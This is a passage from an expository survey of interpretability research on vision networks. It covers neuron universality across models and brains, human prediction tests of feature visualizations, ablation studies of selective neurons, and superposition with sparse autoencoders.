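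Fifty concepts are few compared with the thousands of neurons in these networks. Two neurons can also be each other's closest match without matching closely, since the pair with the highest correlation passes step 4 however low that correlation is. Some matches may also reflect context. In a picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the "tongue" neurons of two networks were both active where the tongue would normally be.

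### Neurons that respond to a picture and its name

CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the web, has a kind of neuron that no one has reported in AlexNet or InceptionV1. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes these neurons, the best known of which responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man, and images of the written word "spider".

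CLIP's training may explain this. A photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" are both likely to have captions that mention spiders, so it helps to treat them alike. Reading is of little use to a network trained on ImageNet's categories. The response to writing also affects CLIP's output. When Goh and colleagues attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

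Goh and colleagues compare these neurons to cells in the human brain. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to her written name. The artificial neurons are strikingly similar to this cell in what activates them, but that similarity doesn't show how the cell or the neurons come to respond that way.

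Later models that answer questions about images take in text as words rather than as pixels. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron in one such model that is active both on parts of an image showing aeroplanes or airports and on words about them. Other neurons in these models respond only to images or only to text. The 50 inputs that most activated one image-only neuron mostly involved lamps, while other neurons had mixed responses.

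### Vision transformers

Transformers have no sliding filters, so the word "neuron" needs a new definition for them. In each block of layers, after the image patches exchange information, a small two-layer network processes each patch separately. Researchers usually call the outputs of this network's first layer the transformer's neurons. Each neuron has one activation per patch, and these activations form a map much like that of a channel in AlexNet.

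Individual neurons in vision transformers seem hard to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a blind comparison between single neurons and directions from a sparse autoencoder in three transformers, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2. People rated 640 sets of pictures per layer, each belonging to a neuron or a direction, as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. The neurons had lower average ratings than the directions in every layer of all three transformers.

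A minority of neurons can be clear even when the average neuron is not, and there is some evidence that different models share these clear neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version of the Rosetta method to transformers with up to 5 billion parameters. It compared image generators with recognition models of about the same size on 50,000 generated images, and kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's single closest match. The generators were diffusion models, on which the 2023 method had failed, possibly because the earlier ones built up an image in many steps, whereas these needed only one.

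The number of shared neurons R grew with the total number of neurons N roughly as

R = c · N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

where c is a constant that depends on the models. The smallest models had about 40,000 neurons and the largest about 600,000, or 15 times as many. If α is 0.6, the largest models have about five times as many shared neurons as the smallest, so the share of all neurons falls to about a third of what it was. In untrained networks, the same procedure found very few pairs and no growth with size, which deals with the worry that mutual matches arise by chance.

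Dravid and colleagues explain this growth as competition for a limited number of neurons. In their model, the feature of rank r has an importance of r^(−β), with β above 1, and s(r) measures how far one neuron is devoted to that feature alone. The network does best if it maximizes

Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s(r)), where Σ s(r) can be at most proportional to N

The logarithm means that making a clean neuron even cleaner helps less and less. The best solution gives the most important features their own neurons and leaves the rest mixed together. The number of features with their own neuron then grows as N^(1/β), which is N^0.6 if β is 5/3, for example. Two networks would share the single-feature neurons, because both need the same important features, but each would mix the other features differently.

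This model also predicts that shared neurons become cleaner in larger networks while the others don't. To check this, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether they had one coherent visual feature in common. In larger versions of CLIP, the answer was yes more often for shared neurons and less often for the others. But these are an AI model's judgments, and they cover only each neuron's strongest responses.

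In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) tested whether more interpretable neurons have closer counterparts in other networks. They used four vision networks: VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. They gave each neuron an automatic interpretability score and found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other three networks. In all 12 comparisons, neurons with higher scores tended to have closer counterparts.

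They also compared cells in two macaque monkeys that had seen the same 3,200 images. The association was again positive but weak, at 0.158 for the 110 cells of one monkey (p = 0.10) and 0.135 for the 58 cells of the other (p = 0.31). Neither result was statistically significant. So there is reasonable evidence that clearer neurons are more widely shared among these networks, but not yet between animals.

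### Shared dimensions instead of shared neurons

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, think that single neurons are too fine-grained to compare across many models. They studied the last layer before the output in 162 vision models. For each model, they calculated how similar the activations were for every pair of photographs in a set of 22,248 photographs of objects. They then summarized these similarities with 50 dimensions per model, each giving every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to animals and another to red things.

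They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. People couldn't interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions mostly grouped photographs by kind of object.

Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how widely its dimensions were shared, and the type of architecture made no significant difference. The size result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Dravid and colleagues, because a count of neurons can grow with the model, whereas the number of dimensions here was fixed at 50.

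Mahner and colleagues also found that models with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting the activity of cells in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, or IT, a late stage of the visual system (the correlation across models was 0.74). These models were also better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Using only the more shared half of each model's dimensions gave an average accuracy of 42% on that task, compared with 37% for the less shared half and 33% for guessing.

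The researchers predicted activity in IT from a weighted sum of a model's dimensions. Such a sum can be accurate even if no single dimension behaves like any cell, so accurate predictions don't show that models and monkeys have the same neurons. The less shared dimensions also explained as much of a model's own similarities as the shared ones did, so a description of only what models have in common would leave out a lot of each model.

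### Cells in the visual cortex

The oldest known similarity between networks and brains is in the first layer. Around 1960, Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats that respond to an edge or bar at a particular angle and position. Other cells respond to a particular angle even when the edge or bar shifts position. The first two layers of InceptionV1 contain neurons of both kinds.

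This likeness is well established, but it is weak evidence that a deep network works like a brain. In 1996, Olshausen and Field got edge filters from a much simpler program. It used no labels and only learned a set of patterns that could be added together, a few at a time, to describe patches of natural photographs. Edges are probably a good way for almost any system to describe natural images.

A feature that researchers found first in a network and then in an animal would be stronger evidence, because nobody could have chosen it for its likeness to biology. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such a finding would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. In *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, Sollich reports on a mouse study by Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) that comes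 fairly close to such a finding.

Ding and colleagues trained a network to predict the responses of cells in V1, used it to compute several images that should excite each cell, and showed these images to mice. In many cells, one part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern, while the other responded to a texture even when it was shifted. In photographs that strongly activated these cells, the border between the two parts tended to fall where finer detail met coarser detail. The cells may therefore help to find the boundaries of objects, as the detectors in InceptionV1 do. However, those detectors don't need a fixed pattern on one side, so the two types are related but not the same.

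Cells in V4, an area between V1 and IT, respond to colours, textures, curves and more complicated shapes. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) began with a large network that predicts how V4 cells in macaques respond to images. They trained smaller networks, each to imitate the large network's predictions for one cell, and removed the filters that weren't needed. According to ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work*, this reduced 60 million parameters to about 10,000 per cell.

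Networks this small can be studied filter by filter. The models of different cells had similar early filters and differed mainly in how they combined them. Cowley and colleagues traced how the model of a dot-responsive cell combines its filters, which gave them a testable hypothesis about the real circuit. They also compressed models of V1 and IT.

These models are useful for studying V4, but they can't be evidence for universality in the way AlexNet's edge filters are. Cowley and colleagues trained them on recordings from monkeys, so the models' outputs resemble V4 by design. Their inner workings could still differ from the brain's, so the dot circuit remains a hypothesis.

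The same applies to *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), which uses models of V4 cells in place of the animal. Its system searches millions of images for those that excite a model cell, has an AI model describe what the images have in common, and generates new images to test the description. MAIA studies artificial neurons in a similar way, and one of its creators, Tamar Rott Shaham, worked on both systems.

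In *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) applied activation maximization with an image generator to neurons in V1, V4 and the back part of IT in monkeys. They showed a monkey a set of generated images and recorded how strongly a cell fired, and a program then changed the generator's input to produce more of what the cell responded to. The program can't calculate a gradient through a living cell, so it has to use the responses alone to decide how to change the input.

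Optimized images partly reflect the generator that draws them, so a search using only a generator of objects would have produced pictures of objects for every cell. Wang and Ponce therefore ran the search with two generators, one that produces textures without coherent objects and one that produces recognizable objects. They report that the cells' preferences align with both textures and objects, and that this alignment changes over time and from area to area.

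Wang warns against calling such a cell a "cat neuron". Harvard University's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons want* explains that people choose and interpret test images by intuition, so they may never show a cell the patterns it responds to most. A cell that responds more strongly to a photograph of a cat than to photographs of a car and a house might respond even more strongly to a texture that has no name.

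Intuition also affects which cells researchers report. Stefano Fusi, who worked on *Rarely categorical and highly separable*, a 2026 study of how cells represent information across the cortex, told Columbia's Zuckerman Institute that neuroscientists spent decades "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood". People who study artificial networks have often done the same when choosing examples to publish. If researchers in both fields mostly report the neurons they can interpret, their lists of edges, curves, dots and faces will look alike even if most of the other neurons have little in common.

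## How far do the pictures and names predict what a neuron does?

If researchers mostly publish the neurons they can interpret, the clearest pages of a catalogue say little about the rest. A fairer test picks neurons at random, shows people the pictures and asks them to predict how each neuron responds to new photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation in this way:

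usefulness = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

The second term matters because people sometimes guess well without any explanation.

### Photographs beat optimized images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such a test on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs and had to choose the one that strongly activated a certain neuron. On one side of the photographs were nine pictures that activate the neuron most, and on the other were nine that activate it least. These eighteen pictures were either ImageNet photographs or optimized images made with Olah and colleagues' method. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

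Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 neurons from nine layers.

| Pictures shown as an explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% |
| Optimized images | 82% |
| None | Close to 50%, the level of guessing |

Optimized images are quite useful, but ordinary photographs are more useful. With photographs, people were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

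A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 other neurons, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With a single strongly activating picture as the explanation, people were right 73% of the time for a photograph and about 65% for an optimized image. With the full set of 18 pictures, these figures rose to 91% and 72%. The 91% for photographs is almost the same as in the first experiment, but the 72% for optimized images is ten points below the first experiment's 82%, so the 82% is only a rough estimate.

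Borowski and colleagues also checked whether hand-picked neurons give too good an impression. They picked nine of the 45 neurons because they looked especially clear, mostly from the appendix to Olah and colleagues' article. People did slightly better on these than on the random ones, but the difference wasn't significant, and nine neurons are too few to rule out a modest effect.

A defender of optimized images could object that photographs have an unfair advantage because the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that photographs are the right test because researchers want to explain how neurons respond to natural images. The experiment found that optimized images had no advantage for predicting those responses, although some defenders, such as Olah and colleagues, think optimized images can show more precisely what a neuron detects because they don't have to look like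 photographs.

Optimized images also activate neurons about ten times as strongly as the photographs do. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization at the activation level that photographs reach, the images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful pattern. Recognizable eyes and fur appear only at activations far above the normal range.

These accuracies all come from a deliberately easy task. The strongly activating photograph was always among the top 110 of 50,000, and the other was among the bottom 20. Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how helpful the pictures could be at best, and they warn that less extreme photographs might give different results.

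### Predicting what a covered patch will do

People can pass this test without knowing what the neuron responds to. If they see nine images of dogs on lawns, choosing a tenth is correct whether the neuron detects dogs or grass. Optimized images should have the greatest advantage in a test that separates these two possibilities.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a plain colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants were asked to choose the copy that still activated the neuron more, so they had to work out which part of the photograph mattered.

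Each group of 50 people saw a different kind of explanation:

| Pictures shown as an explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs with all but one patch blurred, or photographs mixed with optimized images | 66% to 67% |

Every kind of picture helped, but only by about seven points, and no kind was significantly better than another. Olah and colleagues recommend looking at optimized images and photographs together, but in this task the combination was no more useful than either one alone.

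People with no explanation were right 60% of the time because the photograph contains clues. The simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered is right 63% of the time, and so is the rule of choosing the copy in which the square covers a more even area. People shown the pictures did only about four points better than these rules.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result, because the two lead researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the recruited participants. Scores varied more from neuron to neuron. People did well on one that seems to respond to yellow and black, but on most neurons they scored at or just above chance.

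The test may somewhat understate how well the pictures predict what a neuron does. The square covers about a sixth of the image, so it can't separate an eye from the rest of a face. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that they tested a small sample of neurons in one network.

Better images may help too. In the comparison described earlier, Fel and colleagues gave 191 people the same task. MACO images improved people's predictions, while images from the Fourier recipe made no significant difference. The weak 2021 result may therefore partly reflect the recipe rather than image optimization in general.

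### Nine networks and no gain from size

There were reasons to hope that networks newer than InceptionV1 would be easier to interpret. A larger network has more neurons, so more features could each have their own neuron. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on similar features.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with the first task, in which people choose between two whole photographs. They compared nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. They picked 84 neurons at random from each network, and 30 people judged each neuron. More than 1,900 people took part.

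People who were given photographs as the explanation answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not significant, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored lower.

Optimized images were less useful than photographs in every network where the researchers compared them. The gap was smallest in networks like InceptionV1 and in a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples. Optimized images were significantly more useful for that ResNet than for a normal one, which supports the idea that a network's sensitivity to tiny changes in its input is part of what makes these images less useful.

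The study's most important result is that accuracy fell sharply when the test photographs activated the neuron slightly less strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues showed this for two ResNets by repeating the test with the same explanations but with photographs starting at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. When the explanations were optimized images, people did little better than guessing. The neurons people predicted best in the easy test were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder test. A neuron can therefore have a very clear catalogue page and still be hard to predict except on the photographs that activate it most.

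The harder test might be unfair if a neuron's strongest and moderate activations have different causes. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the distributions of activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate group of very strong activations. This only partly rules out different causes, because a smooth distribution can still mix several. For example, nearly all the strong activations of the curve detector 3b:379 come from curves, but many of its weak ones don't. Different causes would also be a reason not to describe a neuron from its strongest activations alone.

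Zimmermann and colleagues concede that people might have scored higher with a better method of explaining neurons. They also point out that their test assumes features correspond to single neurons. People did better than guessing, so the assumption can't be entirely wrong, but the network might also use combinations of neurons, which the test doesn't cover.

### Replacing the participants with a program

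Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that it would cost about $25,000 to test all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons this way with human participants. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore replaced the participants with a program.

The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each of the two photographs in a question, it calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating pictures, and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result d₁ for the photograph that is the right answer and d₂ for the other. The estimated probability of a correct answer is:

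p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (d₁ − d₂)))

The constant α sets how confident the program is. The researchers chose it using 5% of the neurons that people had judged. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 questions.

Suppose the right photograph has a similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating pictures and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, while the other has 0.35 and 0.40. Then d₁ is 0.30 and d₂ is −0.05. If α is 6, p is 0.89. If both photographs were equally similar to both sets of pictures, p would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

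The score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy across the neurons from the 2023 study, and the researchers estimate that noise in the human answers limits the correlation to about 0.82. They also used the score to predict people's accuracy before testing them. They picked the 42 neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in InceptionV1 and a 50-layer ResNet, then tested 236 people on them. People did best on the high-scoring neurons and worst on the low-scoring ones, and their accuracy was close to the predictions.

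With this program, the researchers scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Each network's average score was between about 0.80 and 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks seemed to come from how many nearly uninterpretable neurons they had, since the best neurons scored about 0.95 in every network.

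InceptionV1, the network that researchers have studied most closely, is also the one whose neurons are easiest to predict. This makes it well suited to study, but results from it may overstate how predictable neurons are in other networks.

But a high score doesn't show that a neuron does anything interesting. Even an untrained ResNet scored above chance, apparently because its neurons respond to colour, and colours are easy to match. When the researchers trained this network, its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell for most of the rest of training while its accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as the colour blue as a sign of fish, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If that is right, some low-scoring neurons detect something specific but hard to see, and the negative correlation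 with accuracy is less discouraging than it looks.

Wider layers tended to score higher, which fits the idea that a network with more neurons can represent features in separate neurons, although width often correlates with other properties, such as depth. But in an exploratory test, the directions found by two kinds of sparse autoencoder did not score systematically higher than the original neurons.

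*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures of how clear the common theme of a neuron's examples is and how many distinct themes they contain, and compares both measures with people's judgments. In Gu and colleagues' bird experiment, where an AI model chose between two similar photographs, accuracy was about 66% with strongly activating photographs and slightly lower with a written description. Both figures are well below the 92% from 2020, though the network, the task and the participant all differ.

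### Do optimized images take the same path as photographs?

Optimized images could be poor guides to how neurons respond to photographs if the network processes the two differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* on the output neurons of InceptionV1, whose meanings are known. If an optimized image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

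For each layer, they ranked the activations caused by an optimized image and compared the ranking with the one for a photograph of the same category. They did the same for pairs of photographs from one category and pairs from different categories, and used these as the ends of a scale:

similarity = (r(image, photograph) − r(different)) / (r(same) − r(different))

Here r is the rank correlation between two sets of activations. Suppose that in some layer two photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.5, and photographs of a cat and a pizza have a correlation of 0.3. If the optimized cat image has a correlation of 0.32 with photographs of cats, its similarity is (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1, which is much closer to the level for unrelated photographs than to the level for two cats.

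In about the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the optimized image for a category was about as similar to photographs of that category as photographs of a completely different category were, which is a similarity score close to 0. The score rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images don't explain how the network processes natural ones.

This conclusion seems too strong. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in simple features, such as edges and colours. They argue that it should still match photographs in the layers that detect object parts, and it largely doesn't. But their measure compares all the neurons in a layer at once. An optimized image with strong colours and repeated patterns could activate the right neurons for cats' ears and also hundreds of irrelevant ones, so its similarity would be low.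 The experiment shows that the network's overall response is abnormal, which is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the cat-related part of the image is wrong. It also covers only output neurons and one way of optimizing images. VITAL, which copies the activations of real photographs, might do better.

### What two extreme images can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a researcher could conclude from optimized images if the optimization worked perfectly. Suppose the researcher knows which images activate a neuron most and least, and knows both activations. Can the researcher predict the neuron's activation for a third image?

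Two neurons that each take two pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, show the difficulty:

| Pixels | Neuron A: 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | Neuron B: 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both dark (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Both bright (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Left bright, right dark (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Neurons A and B have the same most and least activating images, with the same activations. A researcher who has only this information can't tell the neurons apart, so any prediction for the third row will be off by at least 0.4 for one of them.

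For neural networks in general, Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of predicting a neuron's activation from the two images that activate it least and most can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between those two activations. That guess is off by at most half the range. No such method can even guarantee to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if the researcher knows that the network was trained to fit data, or that a brighter pixel never lowers the activation. Guarantees are possible only with much stronger knowledge, such as that the activation is a linear function of a single number.

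In the proof, each pixel can take any brightness in its range, which matters for simple neurons. If the length of the whole image were limited instead, a linear neuron's best image would have the same pattern as its weights, as in the earlier example with weights 3 and 4. A's best image would then have a bright left pixel and B's a bright right one, so the researcher could tell the neurons apart. This limit doesn't fix the method for deeper neurons, because their response to one image doesn't determine their response to others.

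Defenders can also reply that the pictures can be useful without a guarantee. The proof covers the worst network that fits the images, while the 82% accuracy in the first experiment shows that the pictures often help with a real network. Geirhos and colleagues agree that optimized images are useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but they don't recommend them for confirming those hypotheses. The researchers who studied curve detectors worked this way, using drawings and photographs to test hypotheses they had formed from the optimized images.

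Someone with access to a network can also modify it so that its optimized images are misleading while it still processes photographs almost normally. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on these images.

### Selective neurons that the network hardly misses

Even an accurate description of what activates a neuron leaves open whether the network needs that neuron. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether neurons that strongly prefer one category matter more than others. They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

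selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the neuron's average activation on the category that activates it most, and m₂ is its average on all the others. If a neuron averages 6 on butterflies and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that is active only on butterflies has a selectivity of 1, and one that responds equally to all categories has a selectivity of 0.

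Next, they set each neuron's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons was no more harmful than removing others.

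The same study also found that networks that had memorized shuffled labels depended more on individual neurons than networks that had learned real ones. Among 200 networks trained on the same data, the five that did best on new images were less affected by the loss of neurons than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues conclude that good networks may not need selective neurons at all. If so, the neurons with the clearest pictures in a catalogue would be some of the least important.

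But the index measures selectivity for a category, not for a feature. A wheel detector helps the network recognize cars, buses and bicycles, so its selectivity for any one of them may be low, even though it responds only to wheels. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study selectivity for features. They did repeat the analysis with mutual information, which can also be high for neurons with information about several categories, and got similar results. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing neurons that were highly selective for the orientation of edges did more damage than removing less selective ones.

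### One bed neuron and 365 kinds of scene

The apparent conflict with earlier findings largely disappears when researchers measure accuracy separately for each category. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single neurons from AlexNet, including a copy trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Neuron 115 in this copy's fifth layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on bedrooms by 15 percentage points and on youth hostels by 23.

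These figures are consistent because overall accuracy is the average over all 365 categories. A 0.2-point drop in that average corresponds to a total of about 73 points across the categories. Bedrooms and youth hostels account for 38 of these points, and the other 363 categories account for the rest.

A selective neuron can seem unimportant when measured by overall accuracy. As an invented example, suppose that in a network with 100 categories, removing a selective neuron lowers accuracy by 20 points on one category and doesn't affect the others, while removing an unselective neuron lowers accuracy by one point on every category. Overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points in the first case and 1 point in the second, so the unselective neuron seems five times as important, even though removing the selective one has 20 times the effect on its category.

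Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective neuron from AlexNet tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but tended to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected category more. For more than half of the fifth-layer neurons in the scene network, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" category by 50 points.

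The largest of 365 drops in accuracy will look big partly by chance, especially with only 200 test photographs per category. However, chance wouldn't explain why the affected categories match the neurons' pictures. Removing the waterfall neuron also affected fountains and hot springs, and removing a wheel neuron from the ImageNet copy harmed categories in which wheels are important. Some categories improved slightly when a neuron was removed, but these had no obvious connection to it.

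Zhou and colleagues also removed several neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular category. Removing five neurons lowered accuracy on that category by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made hardly any difference. The 2020 ski-resort experiment by Bau, Zhu and colleagues fits this result, since removing a few matching neurons made their classifier worse at recognizing ski resorts.

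A neuron's pictures can give some indication of which categories depend on it, but they are a poor guide to how much the whole network depends on it. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some neurons matter for overall performance and others only for a specific category.

### Training a network to do without selective neurons

Removing neurons one at a time can understate their importance, which is a problem for both sides. If two neurons both detect beds, removing either one may do little damage because the other still works. A study that Leavitt and Morcos cite removed neurons in groups, and its results suggested that selective neurons are mildly beneficial after all.

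Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn selective neurons, because it only tests a network that already has them and can't adjust to losing them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained new networks with an added term in the training objective that rewards or penalizes selectivity. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they report that networks don't need to learn selectivity for categories and sometimes do better without that selectivity. They suggest that studying selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring".

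This is strong evidence that selective neurons are not essential to image recognition. It is weaker evidence about AlexNet or InceptionV1, whose training had no such penalty. A network can use a bed neuron to recognize bedrooms even if another network does not need one, and Zhou and colleagues' ablations show that the scene-trained AlexNet does use one.

Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that it is important for learning during the first few passes through the training data. It also notes that Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with more selectivity were more robust to adversarial examples but less robust to the kinds of damage that occur naturally in images.

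## Does a neuron have one meaning?

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 is the standard example of a neuron that seems to mean several things. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they called such neurons polysemantic. They considered whether it might detect something that cats and cars have in common, but rejected this because the images optimized to activate it contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which looked to them like separate targets. Essays such as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* brought the example to general readers.

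If neuron 4e:55 detects one property that cats and cars share, its catalogue page only needs a better name. If it responds to an arbitrary mixture, no single name can describe it, and every circuit that passes through it is ambiguous. The rotation experiment on AlexNet showed that neurons match concepts better than random directions do, but many neurons could still mix several concepts.

### Three features in two neurons

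The usual explanation for an arbitrary mixture is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it gives the features overlapping directions. Two neurons can hold three features if the three directions are 120 degrees apart. Treat the neurons' values as coordinates in a plane:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), teapot = (−0.5, −0.87)

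The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the two values by that feature's coordinates, adding the products and applying ReLU. If the picture contains only a cat, the sums for cat, car and teapot are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the correct values for all three features.

If the picture contains a cat and a car, the neurons' values add up to (0.5, 0.87). The sums are now 0.5 for the cat, 0.5 for the car and −1 for the third object. If the picture contains all three objects, the values cancel to (0, 0) and the next layer detects none of them.

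These errors matter little if the objects are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, two or more appear in only about 1% of the pictures that contain any of them. If each appeared in half of all pictures, that share would be 57%, and the arrangement would be nearly useless. Superposition is therefore most plausible for features that seldom occur together, such as a cat's face and a car at the same spot in a photograph.

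InceptionV1 can't use this exact arrangement, because ReLU prevents its neurons from having negative values. But a similar code works with positive values only. In the next example, each of six objects activates two of four neurons, A to D. A cat activates A and B, a car activates A and C, a teapot activates A and D, and a violin activates C and D. (The other two objects use the remaining pairs.)

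| In the picture | A | B | C | D | Cat reading: A + B − C − D | Car reading: A + C − B − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Teapot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat and violin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A's catalogue page would show cats, cars and teapots, with no apparent common feature. The network could still recognize a cat, unless a violin in the image interfered, but only if a later neuron combined A with the other three neurons in the right way. A real case of superposition should therefore include neurons in the next layer that do this.

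### What sparse autoencoders find in InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from such a code. It rebuilds each list of activations x from as few of its learned directions as possible:

x ≈ b + Σ f(i) · d(i), where f(i) = max(0, w(i) · x + c(i))

Here d(i) is a direction of length 1, f(i) is how active that direction is, and b is a constant. Training adjusts d, w, b and c to minimize

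|x − rebuilt x|² + λ · Σ f(i)

The second term is a price for using directions, and λ sets how high it is.

For the picture with a cat and a car, the four neurons have activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0. If the autoencoder uses one direction per neuron, the f values add up to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. It could instead learn a cat direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and a car direction, (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). Each then needs an f of 1.41, for a total of 2.83. Training favours the cat and car directions because their total is lower.

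However, the autoencoder would find the same directions even if the neurons weren't mixtures. Suppose A detects V shapes, B detects fur and C detects metal. A cat's face is a furry V and the front of a car is a metal V, so the activations are the same as before. "Cat" and "car" are still the directions that describe them most sparsely, even though each neuron has one clear meaning. When an autoencoder splits a neuron into several directions, we learn that the neuron takes part in several recognizable combinations, but not whether its own meaning is arbitrary.

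Gorton's 2024 study, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. Some of the resulting directions respond to curves at orientations that the ten curve detectors in layer 3b miss, and their radial tuning curves are much like those of the neurons. Gorton also found that some neurons with mixed responses split into more specific directions. Gorton modified a newer copy of InceptionV1 to make sure it matched the one in the original Circuits work, so these results concern the same trained weights.

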